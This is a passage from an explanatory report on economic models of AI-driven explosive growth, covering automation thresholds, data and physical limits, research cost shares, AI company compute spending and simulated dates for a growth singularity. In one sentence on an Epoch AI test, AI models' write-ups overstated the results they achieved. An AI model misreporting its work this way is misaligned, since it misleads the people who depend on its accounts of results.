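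The other possibility is that the conclusion is true and the economy has always wasted most of its research effort on trivial variety. In that case, automated researchers that coordinated better could make growth explode even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell thinks this is much less likely, and guesses that most of the decline in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find, as the earlier chapters' threshold assumes, but that some has other causes.

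### Data from economic activity

Research may need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a machine wears out in use or what an experienced nurse notices about a patient. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has advanced quickly because developers found ways to learn from the huge stock of text and images on the internet. Further progress may require a continuous record of what people learn at work. They also point out that more computing power is a poor substitute for more data in AI training.

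If data became the scarcest input, better chips and software would stop adding much to research, and the 13% threshold would no longer apply. But data would still accumulate, because a bigger economy produces more of it. If useful data grew in proportion to output, the threshold would be the same as for a single research sector. At r = 0.32, that means automating all of research and 47% of the human work in goods production. Useful data may grow more slowly than output, since the thousandth copy of a factory provides less new information than the first. If 1% more output brought only 0.5% more useful data, the required share of human work in goods production would be 73%.

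AI systems may also come to need less data. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the data needed to train an AI system to a given ability has roughly halved each year. If people learn from about 10,000 times less data than AI systems do, AI could close the gap within one or two decades at that pace. In fields such as programming, AI systems can also generate some of their own training data. A lack of data would probably constrain AI for longer in medicine and other fields where results take years to appear.

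### Saving

The proof that growth explodes assumes that people invest a fixed share of output. They might save a smaller share as they get richer, or if they expect to be much richer soon. Automation would also change who does the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite work showing that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live on returns from capital, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. That shift could instead lower saving if retired people owned most of the capital and were spending it.

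A standard equation for how households divide spending between the present and the future suggests that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth:

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / c.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and c measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. During an explosion, capital becomes more and more productive, so interest rates rise. If impatience is 2% a year and c is 2, households plan for their consumption to grow 4% a year when the interest rate is 10%, and 49% a year when it is 100%. They can achieve this growth only by continuing to invest. If machines make all the goods, the share of output that households save approaches 1/c as interest rates rise, which is half when c is 2 and a tenth when c is 10.

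A high c therefore slows the explosion without stopping it, unless c rises without limit as people get richer, so that very rich people have almost no use for further consumption. Even then, governments or companies with other aims, such as military strength, might keep investing.

### Physical limits

The physical limits that must eventually end explosive growth may be far off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. People have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion. If resource use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would exhaust a hundredfold margin in about 18 years and a thousandfold margin in about 26. More efficient use of energy and land would extend these periods.

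During an explosion, where the limit lies affects how fast growth gets more than how long it lasts. In the earlier example, an economy starts at 2% growth with ε = 0.5. If a physical limit stopped progress once productivity had risen 100-fold, growth would peak at 20% after 90 years. A limit 100 times higher would raise the peak to 200% but delay it by only nine years. Growth would pass 30% a year only after productivity had risen 225-fold, so a limit below that level would prevent explosive growth by Davidson's definition.

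Some limits may apply much sooner than a shortage of sunlight or land would. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for more. If both are essential, the slow improvement in power plants eventually holds back output, however intelligent the machines become. But an economy can build more power plants, so poor efficiency stops growth only if the plants also run short of fuel, sunlight or space.

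Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the beginnings of agriculture and has met one major bottleneck, when population stopped growing in step with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold. This estimate is weak evidence because it rests on a single past bottleneck. After considering energy, land and capital in more detail, they judge it unlikely that scarce inputs would prevent growth of 30% a year.

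## How much research is automated now, and how long acceleration would take

The thresholds are the share of human work that machines would have to take over, for example 13% when chips and software improve along with everything else. No official statistic measures the share they have already taken over. But companies and universities publish their research spending, and under some conditions the machines' share of a research budget equals η, the effective weight of machines.

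### What a research budget reveals

Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million a year on machines and $60 million on people, and that 1% more of either would raise its research by 0.5%. The extra machines would cost $0.4 million and the extra people $0.6 million. A dollar spent on machines therefore achieves 50% more than a dollar spent on people, and the laboratory gains by moving money from people to machines. It stops gaining only when

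η = spending on machines / (spending on machines + spending on people).

This result holds for any σ, but it requires that the laboratory can move money freely, that its purchases don't affect prices, and that doubling both machines and people doubles the research input.

When σ is below 1, the share of research tasks that machines do can be very different from η. In the earlier example with 90,000 machines and 10 researchers, machines did 90% of research tasks, but η was only 0.01. The share of the budget spent on machines gives the right figure, because a laboratory in this position would spend about 1% of its money on them.

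A budget doesn't distinguish machines that replaced researchers from machines that researchers operate. It also includes equipment that laboratories had before the model's starting date, but this is easy to correct for if σ is 1. For example, if equipment's share of the budget was 13% at the start and machines of all kinds now take 30%, then machines have since taken over (0.30 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 20%, of the work that people were doing.

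### Cost shares in ordinary research and in AI

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, compare ordinary research with AI research, using budgets for ordinary research. US universities spend about 4% of their direct research money on equipment and software, and about 6% in science and engineering. Most science and engineering fields fall between 3% and 20%, with physics and materials science at 15%. University budgets are a weak guide to η because scientists often can't spend staff grants on equipment, but the share in US company accounts is similar, at 13%.

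At an η of 0.1, the feedback from output to research is tiny. With r at 0.32 and a labour share of 0.6, the loop gain is 0.05, which would raise long-run productivity growth from, say, 1% to 1.06%. Jones points out, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), that many of the great inventions since 1870 also automated part of research. The weak feedback may help explain why US growth has still been so steady.

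Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the weights for AI research using the computing cost and performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They also used publication records to estimate the ability of each model's authors. Models from the same year could draw on roughly the same knowledge, so differences in performance should mostly reflect computing power and people. For image classification and object detection together, 1% more computing power goes with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human ability goes with 0.28% to 0.30%. Computing power therefore has a weight of 34% to 37%. Separate estimates for the two tasks range from 29% to 44%.

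Their estimates of σ between computing power and researchers cluster around 1, so these weights need not fall as computing gets cheaper. However, vision researchers had plenty of labelled images to train models on, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that extra computing power may achieve less in fields where data is scarce.

They calculate that productivity growth would rise from its post-war average of 1.2% to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year if all research came to depend on computing as much as vision research does. This probably overstates the effect, because the calculation takes the weight of computing from the vision data but keeps the weight of human researchers at 0.4, a value from earlier studies, although the vision data puts it at about 0.3. Using the vision data for both weights gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5%. Most of the predicted doubling therefore comes from assuming that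 research as a whole responds more strongly to its inputs (a higher λ in the notation used here).

### What AI companies spend

AI companies now spend a larger share on computing than the vision estimates imply is optimal. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. The table leaves out the cost of running models for customers.

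| Company and period | Research computing | Staff | Other costs | Computing as a share of computing and staff | Computing as a share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, January to September | $142 million | $48 million | $86 million | 75% | 51% |
| Z.ai, January to June | $183 million | $72 million | $48 million | 72% | 60% |
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | | | 59% |

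The staff column includes salespeople and managers as well as researchers, so computing's share of research is probably higher than the last column suggests. The Anthropic figures are less certain than the others because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Some of the computing goes into the final training run for each product, which is arguably manufacturing rather than research. But Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs made up a small share of the computing at all three companies it studied.

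These budgets suggest an η between 0.5 and 0.75 in AI research, several times the figure for ordinary research. η could be higher if a chip shortage keeps companies from buying as much computing as they want at the going price. But even if η reached 0.7 in all research, the loop gain at r = 0.32 would be only 0.37, before counting any feedback from better chips and software.

Much of the computing in AI research runs experiments that people design, so a high η there also doesn't mean that AI has replaced most AI researchers. To estimate f_S, the automated share of software research, we would need to compare the cost of running AI systems that do researchers' work with the cost of the human researchers. As a made-up example, if Anthropic had used a tenth of its 2025 research computing to run such systems, it would have spent $410 million on AI labour and at most $2.9 billion on human researchers.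 With σ at 1, f_S would then be at least 12%.

The spending figures for 2026 are much larger, but they are no more informative about f_S because they combine research with serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. The split between research and serving customers can also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that research used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 and a larger share in 2024.

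### More work done, few extra results

Evidence from programming suggests that AI can greatly increase the amount of work done without raising results in proportion. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

If both percentages applied to the same programmers and nothing else changed, they would imply a weight for coding in producing a release, but that weight depends on σ, which a single comparison can't determine. At σ = 1, the weight is about 25% and stays there. At σ = 0.5, it started at 36% and has already fallen to 17%, because the other steps now take up most of the time. Another 2.8-fold rise in coding would increase releases by 30% if σ = 1, but by only 12% if σ = 0.5.

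The study also measures commercial and open-source software, not research. The 30% could understate the gain if each release now contains more than it used to, and the 180% could overstate the extra work if some of the extra code wasn't needed.

Epoch AI tested research more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the method.

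This is good evidence that f_S was below 100% for the models tested, but it doesn't show that f_S was 15% or 2%. A model might write all the code, run every experiment correctly and achieve almost nothing because it chose a poor idea to test. If choosing the idea is essential and only people do it well, η could be low even with most of the other tasks automated. The test also compared the models with a successful human attempt, and most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail. The results may soon be out of date, since by mid-November Epoch AI was already testing Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other work.

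The evidence therefore doesn't show how close f is to 13%. Computing has a large weight in AI research and machines have a small weight in other research, but the share of human research work that AI has taken over since any given date is unknown.

### Simulated dates after a sudden rise in automation

Even if we knew f, the date of an explosion would depend on how fast the feedback works. Davidson and colleagues simulate three cases. The middle column gives the combined strength of the feedback through goods, software, chips and general research. Growth can explode only if this strength exceeds 1.

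| Automated share | Combined feedback | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 |

The first case is the fastest even though its feedback is weaker than in the third. This is probably because software was already improving about threefold a year, so it responds quickly to more research. Chips and general productivity start from much slower growth. An economy's distance past the threshold is therefore an imperfect guide to how soon growth will take off.

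All three dates assume that machines take over the stated share of tasks on the first day and no more after that. The years are counted from that day, not from the present. Gradual automation would spread the acceleration over a longer period, and further automation after the first day would make the singularity arrive sooner.

In the simulations, growth of 200% a year also counts as a singularity. This makes little difference to the dates if the feedback is strong. In the earlier one-variable example with ε = 0.5, output becomes infinite one year after growth reaches 200%.

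The assumption that σ is 1 matters far more. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on the same research, reports that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by about two thirds a year. If training efficiency is a fair measure of useful work per calculation, AI labour grows roughly tenfold each year. At σ = 1, AI with a weight of just 5% in an economy's labour would then raise total labour by 12% every year. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour with the same initial weight would raise total labour by only a one-time 5%.

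Davidson and colleagues say that the six-year figure ignores such bottlenecks. Automating more tasks quickly enough could offset them, but a simulation in which automation stops after the first day can't show how much later the singularity would come.

The simulations also require a very high investment rate, because the economy has to keep turning its output into chips. Today's growth in computing power depends on companies devoting a rising share of resources to it, which can't continue for long. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. At that pace it would exceed total US economic output, roughly $30 trillion a year, within five years. After that, computing could grow only as fast as output and chip quality allowed.

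An economy close to the threshold would take much longer to reach a singularity, perhaps many decades according to Davidson and colleagues. Long-run growth could still be far above today's even if the economy never crossed the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. With the rounded returns used to calculate the 13% threshold, automating 10% of tasks would raise it about 3.6-fold, and automating 12% about ninefold.

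### Forty years, or centuries

Jones and Tonetti get much slower acceleration by setting σ at 0.3 and letting automation continue over time. The table gives the results of their two versions, starting from 2020. The last three rows cover their three assumptions about the hardest tasks.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
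| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | growth rises slowly towards 19% | infinite income before 2060 |
| Machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |
| People keep 3% of tasks for ever | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

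In the private-business simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. The three assumptions about the hardest tasks produce indistinguishable paths for 75 years, even though one eventually leads to stagnation and another to explosive growth.

In the computer-industry simulation, US income per person grows by 4% to 6% a year in the early years, but actual growth since 2020 has not matched this. The simulation's end date is therefore better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers did. Nobody knows when or whether that improvement will start.

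The private-business economy can approach 19% growth while below the threshold because its Φ (Jones and Tonetti's version of the loop gain) is 0.95. As in the lab-equipment model, the feedback multiplies population growth. Each year's 1% rise in population leads to further rises in output of 0.95%, 0.90% and so on, which add up to 19%. With a Φ of 0.9, they would add up to 9%, and with a Φ of 0.98, to 49%.

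The approach to that rate is extremely slow. In their model λ is 1, and if capital and automation keep pace with output, the idea production function gives

yearly percentage change in the growth rate = n + (1 − 1/Φ) × growth of income per person,

where n is population growth. When Φ is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs all the extra research that growing incomes pay for. Only population growth can then push the growth rate up, and by no more than 1% of its current value each year. At a Φ of 0.95, growth of 2% this year becomes 2.018% next year. It takes more than 200 years to reach 9.5%, which is half of the long-run rate.

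The next table applies this formula to an economy that starts at 2% growth with a population growing at 1% a year.

| Φ | Long-run growth of income per person | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 1 | rises without limit | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 1.05 | infinite after 244 years | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 2.06 | infinite after 68 years | 9.9% | – |

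Growth accelerates even more slowly in the full simulation than in the formula, which ignores delays in capital and automation. At a Φ of 0.95, the formula gives growth of 3.2% after 55 years, compared with 2.5% in Jones and Tonetti's simulation for 2075.

For the computer-industry case, Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb puts the singularity 23 years away, compared with 40 years in their simulation. They describe the rule as a rough approximation. It measures the strength of the acceleration by Φ − 1, but their idea production function implies (Φ − 1)/Φ, which is about half as large. Starting from 4.2% growth, the formula above gives 38 years, close to the simulated date.

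In an economy well past the threshold, acceleration could take six years or 40. The six-year simulation leaves out weak links, and the 40-year one leaves out the separate feedback through chips and software. Near the threshold, growth statistics would do little to show which side an economy was on, because even after 50 years, growth with a Φ of 0.9 differs from growth with a Φ of 1.05 by only about 0.6 percentage points.
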